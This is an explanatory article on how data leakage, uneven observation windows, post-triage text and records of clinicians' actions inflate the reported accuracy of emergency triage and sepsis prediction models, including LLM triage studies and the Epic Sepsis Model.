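The number of measurements carries similar information. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* notes that staff chart vital signs more often in unstable patients. In Albacete, nurses or physicians re-evaluated 22% of patients at the most urgent level and 10% of those at the second least urgent. The count also grows with time, so patients who wait for a bed after admission accumulate more readings than patients who go home.

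The highest and lowest values over a whole visit also partly reflect how many readings staff took. As readings accumulate, the highest heart rate can only rise and the lowest oxygen saturation can only fall. Suppose a loose finger probe gives a false reading below 92% once in every 50 measurements. A healthy patient then has a 2% chance of a low minimum after one reading and an 18% chance after ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

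Summaries of vital signs, such as the lowest saturation, are legitimate if they use only measurements taken by the prediction time. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Şakiroğlu and Çolak, 2026) predicted hospital admission every 30 minutes for two hours after arrival, using 387,407 visits from MIMIC's emergency module. Each prediction used the lowest saturation, lowest blood pressure and highest heart rate recorded up to that moment. A minimum saturation below about 90 to 92% multiplied the odds of admission by roughly two to four. This is a useful warning at two hours, because staff could have seen the dip by then. A minimum calculated over the whole visit would also include dips that happened after the prediction.

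Summarizing a patient's readings by the last value is particularly risky because that reading is the closest to the outcome the model predicts. Staff usually want acceptable vital signs before they send someone home, so a discharged patient's last reading is often a check that supported the discharge. The last reading of a patient who goes to intensive care may come from the minutes before the transfer.

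### Missing values

A missing-value indicator is a column that records whether a measurement exists, so it can leak information in the same way as "lactate ordered". The paediatric review recommends such indicators because laboratory ordering reflects what clinicians suspect. This advice is sound when the indicator shows what was missing at the prediction time, but an indicator of what was still missing at the end of the visit leaks information recorded after the prediction.

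Developers can unintentionally create an indicator of whether a patient was tested. Many fill missing values with a fixed number, such as zero. No living patient has a haemoglobin of zero, so a model can separate tested from untested patients by checking whether the value is above a very low threshold. Filling missing values with the median hides this a little, but the many identical values still stand out.

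A missing test result at triage means that staff have not tested the patient yet, whereas in the finished record it means that they never did. A model trained on finished records treats a missing result as a sign of lower risk, because physicians saw no need for the test. For a new arrival, a missing result gives no information about the patient's risk.

Missing measurements can mark the sickest patients as well as the healthiest. In Albacete, nurses recorded blood pressure for 80% of patients at the second most urgent level, but for only 27% at the most urgent and 12% at the least urgent. They probably took many of the sickest patients straight to treatment. A model that can combine columns could use others, such as age or complaint, to tell the most urgent patients from the least urgent.

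### Elapsed time and treatments

Length of stay is known only after the visit, but developers may be tempted to use it as an input because every record has it. In the Dutch hospital, the median stay was short at both ends of the scale, at 1.9 hours for level 1 and 1.7 hours for levels 4 and 5. A model that also had data on fluids could easily separate these two groups, because half the level 1 patients received fluids and almost none of the least urgent did. A developer who looked only for a simple trend across levels might wrongly conclude that length of stay was harmless.

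Unlike total length of stay, the time elapsed so far is a fair input, because it is known when the model runs. *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay*, a study of hospital inpatients, found that hours since admission were among the strongest predictors of how much longer a patient would stay. Elapsed time can add little to a model that always runs at the end of triage, because it is nearly the same for every patient. Length of stay can also be the label, as it is for Lin and colleagues (2024), who predict it from the triage form in *Interpretable Deep Learning System for Identifying Critical Patients*.

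Treatments reveal what a clinician concluded. Lasko and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model trained on data that include antibiotics, which learns that somebody had already suspected an infection. Şakiroğlu and Çolak counted the medicines that staff dispensed before each prediction. When they removed these counts as a check, the AUROC at two hours fell from 0.817 to 0.809, a loss of more than half of the gain since arrival. They acknowledge that the counts partly reflect the physician's emerging plan for the patient. The counts were available at the time of the two-hour prediction, so using them is not leakage, but the physician may learn little from them beyond what he or she already thinks.

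The effect of treatment data can be hard to guess. In the same model, a larger total of dispensed medicines raised the predicted risk of admission, but a greater variety of medicines lowered it after adjusting for the total. Şakiroğlu and Çolak suggest that patients who received several drugs for pain and nausea often felt better and went home.

### Windows of unequal length

Several of these routes operate at once when records end at the event for some patients and at discharge for the others, a mistake that Lasko and colleagues describe for sepsis. Suppose nurses measure vital signs on arrival and then every hour. The 100 critical patients go to intensive care after two hours, and the other 900 leave after four. To avoid leakage, the developer removes everything recorded after the transfer. Critical patients then have three readings each, and the others have five. A model that uses only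 the number of readings, and treats fewer readings as higher risk, has an AUROC of 1.0.

At triage, every patient has one reading. One is closer to three than to five, so the model flags all 1,000 patients as critical. This is the opposite of the error in the lactate example, where the model flagged no one.

Even if the count were deleted, elapsed time would separate the groups in the same way. The highest and lowest values also come from a longer period for patients who were not critical. These patients have more chances of an extreme reading, so the model may even learn that a low minimum saturation is reassuring.

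The remedy is to use the same window for every patient. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* does this with a landmark design. It sets the prediction time at when the nurse finalises the triage record and counts critical events in the following 72 hours.

Models that predict at later times need a rule for patients who have already left. Şakiroğlu and Çolak included all 77,481 test visits at every half-hour mark and stopped updating the data for patients who had gone. By two hours, 9,069 visits had ended, so predictions for them were no longer useful. Excluding these visits changed the AUROC only from 0.817 to 0.815.

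Şakiroğlu and Çolak cut off each patient's data at departure from the department, not at the physician's decision, so medicines given while an admitted patient waits for a bed enter the model. They write that no data from after the decision entered the model, but a cut-off at departure cannot guarantee that. The data from Siddappa and colleagues' second hospital have the same weakness.

### Studies that add later data to triage data

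Comparing a triage-only model with one that has more data is informative only within a single study. A systematic review summarised in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.93 for admission models trained only on triage data, a difference larger than any of the gains below.

| Study | Label | AUROC at the triage stage | AUROC with later data | Later data |
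|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agius and colleagues | Nurse's priority, high or low | 0.80 | 0.81 | Blood tests |
| Agius and colleagues | Admission | 0.86 | 0.90 | Blood tests |
| Mansella and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.799 | 0.844 | First lactate value |
| Şakiroğlu and Çolak | Admission | 0.805 | 0.817 | Vital signs and medicines up to two hours |

Agius, Cassar and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level, hospital admission, and admitting ward*, used data from 653,546 visits to Malta's main public hospital to build a Stage 1 model for triage and a Stage 2 model that adds eight blood tests once results arrive. Stage 2 predicts the nurse's priority level very slightly better, but this gain is leakage, because the study aims to improve triage and nurses don't have the results when they choose the level. The models also rely on very different features. The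 two complaint categories account for 85% of feature importance in Stage 1 and 43% in Stage 2, where blood tests make up most of the difference. A model like Stage 2 could therefore do much worse than Stage 1 at a triage desk, where blood results aren't available.

A model that predicts admission can legitimately use blood tests if it runs after the results arrive, but 0.90 may not be the right figure for that use. Agius and colleagues replaced missing values with zeros or a "missing" label, so the model's inputs showed which patients never had a test. Three items from the same routine blood count (haemoglobin, the variation in red cell size and the white cell count) made up 62% of the feature importance, while troponin, a marker of heart damage, made up 1%. The model probably used the blood count partly as a sign that staff had drawn blood.

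Stage 1 also has a leak. Its inputs include "Imaging done at ED", the third most important feature for predicting admission, although Agius and colleagues describe the medical evaluation as coming after triage. The Stage 1 AUROC of 0.86 is therefore probably too high for a triage model. If so, the leak also understates the legitimate gain from blood tests.

Mansella and colleagues make a more careful claim. Lactate improved the prediction of death for patients who had already had the test, and a physician who has the result can legitimately use it. It hardly improved the prediction of intensive care, where the AUROC rose from 0.709 to 0.715. They suggest that measuring lactate at triage might help to find dangerously ill patients in level 3, but call this hypothetical. Their AUROC of 0.844 for death does not estimate how well lactate would work as a routine triage test, because a physician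 had seen a reason to test every patient in the analysis.

Most of Şakiroğlu and Çolak's gain over two hours is legitimate, since they describe it as a gain from monitoring, not triage performance. Their model at arrival has a small leak because it counted the medicines a patient took at home using any list that staff completed before the patient left the department. When they restricted the count to lists completed within 15 minutes of arrival, the model's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.801.

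*Predicting Adult Hospital Admission from Emergency Department Using Machine Learning* describes a model for five hospitals in the Mount Sinai system in New York that uses vital signs, laboratory results and triage notes. The paper claims the model can predict admission from 30 minutes after arrival. Few laboratory results are back that early, and for the man with abdominal pain they took two hours. The claim holds only if the test set contains nothing reported after the first 30 minutes.

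Models often mix triage data with later data. *Predicting Hospital Ward Admission from the Emergency Department*, a systematic review, lists one model that combines the triage level with the first diagnosis, diagnostic tests and medication, and another that relies on a long panel of blood tests. Both may help a bed manager later in the visit, but neither could be used at triage.

A triage model can use additional data without using anything recorded after triage. Hong, Haimovich and Taylor (2018), in *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning*, trained models on triage information alone, on patient history alone and on both together. Any gain from the history is legitimate if that history was already in the record when the patient arrived.

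## Text written after triage

Free text is harder to date than a heart rate or a laboratory result. A clinician may write a note over several hours, and the database may keep only the finished text with a single timestamp.

Suppose the triage nurse opened the note for the man with abdominal pain at 14:10 and, after repeating his vital signs, added a line at 16:30 that read "now feverish, physician informed, CT planned". If the database stores only the time the note was opened, a cut-off at 14:16 keeps the line added at 16:30. If it stores only the time of the last change, the cut-off removes the whole note, including the complaint recorded at triage.

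A developer may not know which of these times the database holds. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a recorded time may be when staff did something, when they planned to do it or when they registered it, and a data set's documentation should specify which. If many recorded times fall on the exact hour, such as 08:00, staff may have entered the data at some other moment. The guide suggests moving such entries to the end of the relevant period, for example the end of the nurse's shift. That would be safe for a triage model, but the model would lose nearly all of the current visit's entries with such times.

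*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* lists notes written later as a form of leakage and recommends freezing the information visible at the moment of prediction. For notes, this requires the text as it stood at that moment, which cannot be recovered from the finished document.

A correctly dated note can also contain a decision that staff have not yet formally entered. The physician decided to admit the man at 17:40 but might have written "will probably need surgery" at 16:20, after seeing the white cell count. A developer who removes everything recorded after the admission decision would keep that sentence.

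Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied this problem in 1,956 planned spine operations. They trained a language model to predict from clinical notes whether a patient would go home the day after surgery. Although they had filtered the notes by time, "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the words that contributed most to the predictions. Notes from the day of surgery often contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". A model that runs that evening could legitimately use such a note, but a triage model could not, because no physician has made a plan at triage.

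### Histories taken from discharge summaries

Language models can use long narratives, so researchers testing them on triage have looked for richer text than the few words in a triage record. In *From Triage to Discharge*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers on language technology in emergency care, five of them about triage. They write that triage evaluations typically use notes or records containing information that accumulated during the visit, and that this inflates apparent accuracy.

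In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025) used the history of present illness from the discharge summaries of 2,000 patients in MIMIC-IV. In this paragraph of the summary, a physician recounts how the illness began and developed. For the man with abdominal pain, a surgeon signed the discharge summary almost four days after triage.

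Gaber and colleagues tested three Claude models and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could look up PubMed abstracts. The models had to assign an ESI level from the history and basic patient information, with or without the vital signs measured at triage. The version with PubMed access matched the nurse's level most often, in 65.75% of cases with vital signs and 64.10% without. Gaber and colleagues also reported "range accuracy", which accepts an answer one level too urgent but requires an exact answer for level 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest range accuracy, 82.4% with vital signs.

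Adding vital signs raised exact agreement by only 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Gaber and colleagues suspect this is because the models handle numbers poorly. It may also be because a history written by a physician already shows how ill the patient was.

Gaber and colleagues give conflicting accounts of when their data were recorded. In their discussion, they acknowledge that clinical notes may introduce bias because triage usually comes before the physician's full assessment. In their methods, they write that their approach ensures the data accurately reflect the patient "at the time of emergency department triage". This is true of the vital signs, which come from MIMIC's triage table, but not of the text.

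They also dropped every history that mentioned "ED" or "ER", reasoning that these references added nothing about the symptoms. This filter probably removed many histories that described tests and treatment in the department, but it would keep one that said "CT showed a perforated appendix" without mentioning either term. They also excluded patients who had died, a filter that could not be applied at triage.

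In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) used the same method to test models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. They trained eight open models on part of a set of 2,083 cases and tested them on about 418 others from the same set. The best, Qwen3-4B, matched the nurse's level in 65.98% of test cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not trained on these cases, matched it in 62.68%, or about 14 fewer patients. Another small model, Mistral-7B, recognised 8 of the 33 level 1 patients, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised none.

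Zhang and colleagues conclude that small local models can be clinically competitive for decision support in emergency departments. The limitations they list include the uneven mix of ESI levels, the small number of level 1 patients and the use of a single database, but not when physicians wrote the text.

### Who has a discharge summary

Hospitals write discharge summaries for admitted patients, so using these summaries also limits which patients are in the test. Of the 2,083 cases that Zhang and colleagues used, 54% were level 1 or 2, twelve were level 4 and none was level 5. About one in 200 visits in MIMIC's emergency module passed all the filters. Gaber and colleagues also had few level 4 cases and no level 5 cases.

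This mix makes the lenient score almost meaningless. A program that ignored the patient and always answered "level 2" would score as follows on the cases of Zhang and colleagues:

| Level the nurse recorded | Cases | Exact match | Range accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | 962 | Right | Right |
| 3 | 938 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | 12 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | 0 | – | – |
| All | 2,083 | 46.2% | 91.2% |

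Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest range accuracy of any model in the study, at 82.54%. Giving the constant answer for every patient would score almost nine points higher, but it would be useless to a nurse, who needs to tell level 2 from level 3.

The exact-match results are more informative, since 66% is well above 46%. But they come almost entirely from patients at levels 1 to 3 who were ill enough to stay in hospital, so they provide almost no evidence about how often a model would send someone with a sprained ankle to level 2, an error that would matter when the department is busy. The trained models may also have gained some accuracy by learning that levels 4 and 5 hardly ever occurred, which would make them less accurate at a real triage desk.

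### Comparing pairs of patients

Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, used earlier text and a broader group of patients. They started from 251,401 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. For each visit they took the first note by an emergency clinician and kept only the chief concern, the history of present illness and the review of systems (questions about symptoms elsewhere in the body). They left out vital signs, examination findings and the physician's assessment.

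Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 the histories of two patients at a time and asked it to pick the more urgent one. They built 10,000 pairs, 1,000 for each combination of two different ESI levels, and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the recorded levels. GPT-4 was right in 89% of pairs. It was almost perfect for level 1 against level 5, but right in only 75% of pairs for level 2 against level 3, a harder and more useful distinction. When they weighted the pairs to match the department's mix of levels, accuracy fell to 83%.

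The study's first author, a resident physician, judged 500 of the pairs from the same text and got 86% right, compared with 88% for GPT-4. The comparison is a fair test of reading physicians' notes, but it does not include a triage nurse, who would have seen the patient in person without a physician's history to read.

Williams and colleagues give as their first limitation that a patient may wait between triage and the physician's review, so the note may contain information that was unavailable when the nurse chose the level. They respond by checking that patients with more urgent levels were more likely to be admitted and to die within 30 days of admission. This check supports the ESI level as a measure of urgency, but it doesn't indicate how the model would have scored with text written at triage.

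When several notes for a visit had the same time, they chose the longest, which may also have made the text more complete.

### The case for later notes as a stand-in

The case for using these notes is stronger than their timing suggests, because the facts in a history mostly concern the time before arrival. The man's pain, for example, had begun that morning, and he could have told the triage nurse everything he later told the physician. The nurse also hears and sees more than the triage record contains, so a model that receives only the record has less information than the nurse it is meant to match. Gaber and colleagues describe the history as the earliest record of symptoms in the physician's notes, and write that recordings of the first contact with staff would be ideal but are unavailable. Williams and colleagues expect automated systems to collect such histories in future, without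 waiting for a clinician.

A physician writes a history with some idea of the diagnosis. At triage, the man might have said that his stomach had hurt since the morning. By Saturday, the surgeon might summarise the same illness as pain that began around the navel, moved to the lower right side and came with vomiting, which is the textbook description of appendicitis. Every part of it might have been true at 14:16, but the surgeon knew which parts mattered. A nurse would have had to ask the right questions to get the same account at triage, but the model receives it even if the nurse didn't ask them.

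It is less clear how much this raises the scores when the label is the nurse's ESI level. A model that recognised appendicitis and answered "level 2" would be marked wrong, because the nurse chose level 3 for this man. Later text helps a model match the nurse only where the nurse already knew or suspected what the physician later wrote. It probably helps overall, since a fuller history is usually consistent with the nurse's judgement. To measure the effect, researchers would have to test the same model on the same patients, once with the triage text and once with the later history. Gaber, Zhang, Williams and their colleagues used only the later text.

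Results from studies that use triage text cannot replace that test. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven language models only what staff had recorded at triage for 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The best value was 0.467. They report a raw accuracy of 61.7% for the leading models, only a few points below the 65.75% that Gaber and colleagues found. This small gap shows little about the effect of later text, because in the Thessaloniki study physicians had assigned the levels, the models were different, and patients did not have to be admitted to hospital to be included.

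A test that uses triage text can still be unrepresentative. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested their models on triage notes from 353 of about 117,600 visits to a children's hospital. They included only visits with complete records and a past medical history other than "none", which excluded previously healthy children. They acknowledge that this selection favours well-documented visits and may make the cases less ambiguous than those in routine triage.

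These studies can all show how well a model extracts urgency from a given kind of text, and which of several models does it better. But estimating a model's accuracy at the triage desk requires text available at triage, from the patients seen there.

### A triage note that locks

Konieczka, Żukowska-Karolak and Kłosiewicz (2026) came much closer to this in *Initial Emergency Department Triage Narratives for Predicting Hospital Admission*. Their hospital in Poznań, Poland, uses an electronic triage card that locks when staff complete it. If staff triage the patient again, the system creates a separate record and keeps the first. Most finished notes lack this safeguard.

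Konieczka and colleagues studied adults at ESI levels 3 to 5. They trained simple statistical models on 51,735 visits from April to December 2025 and tested them on 40,433 visits from the first half of 2026. The outcome label was admission, including agreed transfers to other hospitals. Of the patients, 56% were at levels 4 and 5, compared with 12 of the 950 patients at levels 3 to 5 in Zhang and colleagues' data.

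| Inputs | AUROC for admission | AUROC for intensive care or death within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| ESI level only | 0.681 | 0.764 |
| Structured triage data | 0.763 | 0.904 |
| Text only | 0.800 | 0.858 |
| Structured data and text | 0.835 | 0.913 |

The text clearly helped to predict admission, but it helped partly because there was so little structured data. In the test period, staff recorded a pulse for 48% of patients and a breathing rate for 6%. A hospital with complete vital signs might gain less from the text.

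The gain was much smaller for intensive care or death (0.009) than for admission (0.072). One reason may be that the structured data already predicted the critical outcome well. Another possible reason is that admission depends partly on local arrangements, such as which specialists take which patients, and a triage note can mention these arrangements.

The fitted model supports this second reading. The words that raised the predicted risk of admission included the Polish terms for ophthalmology and orthopaedics, "ustalone" ("arranged") and "crp", a blood test for inflammation. A patient who arrives with a referral letter may well have a blood result and an arranged admission before triage, in which case the words are admissible. If staff added them after calling a specialist, they are leakage. Only the time a word was recorded could distinguish the two cases.

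Konieczka and colleagues could not check those times because the data they exported for research had no completion times, assessment identifiers or edit history. The investigator who exported the data confirmed that the extraction had selected the first assessment and that the locking mechanism had not changed during the study. Konieczka and colleagues regard this as support for the intended design, but not as proof that every note preceded later information. They add that the missing evidence does not establish leakage.

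The median note shrank from 124 characters in November 2025 to 55 in December, and stayed at about 50 throughout the test period. The cause is unknown, but staff may have changed how they wrote, or the export may have changed. The AUROC stayed between 0.824 and 0.848 in every month of the test period, so the model still worked on the shorter notes. A model trained on the December notes alone reached only 0.801, but it was trained on far fewer visits.

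### Masking telltale words

When developers can't establish when staff wrote a text, they often try to remove the words that reveal the outcome. The simplest method is to delete the expressions on a fixed list. Konieczka and colleagues removed set expressions for admission and wards before training their main model, but "arranged" and the names of specialties remained. The main model's AUROC for admission was 0.835. Retraining with a stricter list gave 0.836, as did retraining on the symptoms field alone.

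These checks make it unlikely that a few obvious phrases produced the result. They can't rule out leakage, because a later addition such as "low blood pressure after fluids" doesn't mention admission and would stay in the text. Konieczka and colleagues likewise write that masking tests dependence on selected words and can't show when staff wrote the notes.

Cho and colleagues used a trained model to choose the words. Their procedure has four steps:

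1. Train a language model on the notes without removing anything.
2. Calculate how much each word contributes to the predictions, using a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs.
3. Mask the words that both contribute strongly and appear on a list of terms related to discharge.
4. Train the same kind of model again on the masked notes.

This procedure finds words that matter in practice, but it misses any revealing word that is not on the list in step 3. It also leaves the rest of the sentence in place. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, masking removes "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", and the remaining words still point to an early discharge. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may infer a masked word from its context, and that some of the masked language may reflect legitimate clinical planning.

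In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), a related paper by the same group, Cho, Sutari and colleagues found that masking lowered the AUROC of a text-only model from 0.88 to 0.85 and the share of next-day discharges it caught from 68% to 57%. The small drop in performance could mean that the telltale words had contributed little, or that the model used other words instead.

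When Cho and colleagues combined the masked text with structured data, three models based on decision trees stopped predicting next-day discharge for anyone at the usual 50% threshold. They attribute this to the masking, but their figures suggest that discharge was also much rarer in the masked test. The accuracy of a model that predicts every patient will stay equals the share of patients who stayed, which was 96% in the masked test and 78% (243 of 313) in the unmasked test. That difference could by itself have kept every predicted probability of discharge below 50%, so the result is poor evidence of what masking does.

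For a triage model, masking words like "admitted" is at most a useful check on text that staff probably wrote by the time of triage. It can't remove all the later information from a physician's note or discharge summary, because that information also affects which symptoms the writer includes.

### Revealing the conversation step by step

Another approach is to control what the model receives at each moment. *ELICITED*, the benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient, splits the information about each of 4,041 MIMIC visits into three parts. The model playing the clinician starts with what staff could see at the beginning of triage. The model playing the patient has facts a patient could report if asked, such as when the symptoms began and which medicines they take. Neither model receives the recorded ESI level or any information about what happened after triage.

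A checking step compares each fact the simulated patient discloses with the record, and stores the fact's source and the conversation turn in which it first appeared. If a test result from after triage entered the conversation, a researcher could trace it to its source, which is impossible with a paragraph from a discharge summary. Separating information from before and after triage still depends on the timestamps in the source data, and MIMIC's triage assessment has no timestamp of its own.

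*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* tests how a model's answer changes as the conversation goes on. The researchers used 425 simulated conversations and 50 written by emergency clinicians. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, for an ESI level after the first four turns and again after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns.

Given the complete structured record, the models reached weighted kappas of 0.592 to 0.701. Agreement was lower at every point in the conversations, even after the whole interview, so missing information can't explain the whole drop. The models seemed to settle on a triage level from the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint. Deleting those turns changed the results at every later point, but deleting later turns made almost no difference.

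More conversation even made some models worse. In the four open models, the average surprisal of the correct level rose between the first and last checkpoints, meaning that the probability they gave it typically fell by a factor of about two to six. The models could identify warning signs in the later turns when asked, so they had difficulty using those signs to choose a level.

In another test, each model could choose when to answer. The best model reached a kappa of 0.295 on 50 simulated conversations. Three expert clinicians who read the same conversations waited longer before answering and reached kappas of 0.887 to 0.943.

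The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high, since nurses' accuracy was 59% in studies cited in the ESI handbook. The sample contained similar numbers of patients from most levels, which makes a high kappa easier to reach than in a real department, where many patients are level 3. The simulated patients may also have described their condition more clearly than real ones do. Even so, the models had the same text as the clinicians and did far worse. A good score on a completed record can therefore overstate a model's ability to triage, even if nothing in that record was written after triage.

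## Data that record a clinician's judgement

A cut-off at the prediction time removes information that did not exist yet, but it keeps data that exist only because a clinician already suspected illness. The physician who saw the man with abdominal pain at 15:05 ordered blood tests and a CT scan. A model run at 15:10 could legitimately use those orders, and they would raise his predicted risk of admission. The physician would learn little from the prediction, because the same concern had led them to order the scan.

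Care-process signals are data that exist because a clinician decided to act, whatever the result of the action. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) distinguish orders from their results. An order for a non-routine blood test records a clinician's decision, while the white cell count that comes back describes the patient. The paper groups routine orders with results, because no clinician chose those orders for that patient in particular.

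Troponin, a marker of heart damage, is one example. A model may learn that patients with a troponin order are more likely to be having a heart attack. This helps it predict death but gives the physician who ordered the test no new information. If the result is normal, the physician may rule out a heart attack while the model still rates the patient as high-risk because of the order.

### Four problems in clinical records

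In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang and colleagues separate leakage from three problems that can remain when every timestamp is correct. Each can arise in an emergency department:

| Problem | Emergency example | Available in time? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A model that predicts at 14:16 uses a white cell count reported at 16:08 | No | Freeze the record as staff could see it at the prediction time |
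| Judgement in the inputs | A model that predicts at 15:10 uses a CT order from 15:05 | Yes | Trace the origin of each input, and test the model on predictions made before staff showed signs of suspicion |
| Judgement in the label | A sepsis label requires a culture order and antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody suspected counts as free of sepsis | Yes | State what the label means clinically and how staff confirm it |
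| Treatment that changes the outcome | A patient with very low blood pressure gets fluids within minutes and avoids intensive care, so similar patients look safe in the records | Yes | Present the prediction as a risk under usual care, and study the effect of treatment with a causal design |

When a label depends on clinicians' judgement, a model's late warning can appear early. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, a widely used definition. A model could therefore warn hours before that onset time but after the clinicians would have started antibiotics.

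Nobody records the moment when a clinician first suspects an illness, so researchers need a substitute, which Yang and colleagues call a recognition proxy. It can be the first note that mentions the suspicion, the first relevant test order or the first treatment. But clinicians may write notes late, a protocol may trigger an order without any suspicion, and treatment usually comes after the decision. Yang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose the proxy in advance and repeat the analysis with other proxies.

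To claim that a model recognised an illness before the clinicians did, researchers would also need to know when the record first contained enough evidence of it. Yang and colleagues propose that reviewers judge this at successive times, seeing only what was in the record at each. For the man with abdominal pain, reviewers would probably find too little evidence at 14:16 and 15:16, and enough at 16:16, after the white cell count. But the physician had ordered the CT scan at 15:05, presumably after examining his abdomen. Care-process signals such as this order predict so well partly because they reflect what a clinician saw and felt but had not yet written down.

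### How much orders reveal

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, simply having had the test was linked to whether a patient was alive three years after the study year, allowing for age, sex and race. It was linked to a higher risk of death for 211 of these tests and a lower risk for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

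They then compared each test's result with the hour and day of the week it was ordered and the time since the previous test of the same kind. Patients with a normal white cell count at 4 a.m. had a survival rate of 85.4%, lower than patients with abnormal counts at 4 p.m. (93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones). Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 a.m. unless they are worried about the patient.

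Either the result or the circumstances improved the prediction for 174 tests, and the circumstances were the better predictor for 118 of them. The two kinds of information were not interchangeable, because for 127 tests a model with both predicted better than a model with either one alone.

These figures do not apply directly to emergency care. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models with one type of test at a time, and their patients included people visiting outpatient clinics. The hour of a test partly separates inpatients from clinic visitors, although the clinical setting explained only some of the effect. A 4 a.m. test is probably less informative in an emergency department, which is open all night.

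The amount of data in a patient's record can also indicate how ill the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, counted the days with laboratory results for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Severely ill patients had about five times as many such days as healthy ones. A triage model could legitimately use the number of tests a patient had before triage, which the triage nurse may well not know.

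Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could perform using clinicians' actions, without test results, vital signs or notes. They used 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals. The inputs were demographic and admission details plus the items charged to the patient on the first calendar day, such as a chest X-ray, two troponin tests or a dose of aspirin. They compared this model with published models that had the full records of 216,221 patients from two hospitals.

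| Outcome | AUROC, charges model | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The paper describes the charges model as only modestly worse. That is fair for readmission and long stays, but for death, the charges model ranked 11% of pairs wrongly, compared with 5% for the full-record model. The comparison can't show that the full-record models relied on clinicians' actions, because orders and vital signs both reflect how ill a patient is, and two models could reach similar scores from different data. The comparison does show that a high AUROC is poor evidence that a model has found anything the clinicians had not.

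A model trained only on patients with heart attacks predicted their outcomes better than the model trained on all patients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that the same action, such as an order, can mean different things in different contexts, which would make it harder to infer a clinician's thinking across all patients.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known test of whether a model predicts ahead of clinicians concerns a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic record software to hospitals. The early version used antibiotics among its inputs and gave each patient a new score every 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics,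 fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. They took the highest score of each stay and repeated the calculation with progressively earlier limits:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of alerts that were right | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
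| Also before the first sign of a treatment plan | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The AUROC fell to 0.53 with the blood culture order alone as the cutoff, but only to 0.61 with the fluid order as the cutoff. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) concluded that the model was responding to whether patients had received tests or treatments.

The Epic model probably relies on clinicians' actions, but this explains only part of the drop in its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues ran the same test on their own simple model, which used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting earlier, with less data, is harder for any model. Perhaps the other 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop reflects its reliance on clinicians' actions.

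Using each patient's highest score may also distort the figures, because a longer period gives more chances of a high score. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, which allows for about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis have no such limit, so their highest score presumably came from the whole stay, which had a median of 86 hours, or about 260 scores. This would lower the AUROC and could explain a value below 0.5. In the first row of the table, the bias would raise the AUROC, since patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours. The early model was poor at warning clinicians in advance, but its AUROC of 0.47 may understate how well it ranked patients at any one moment.

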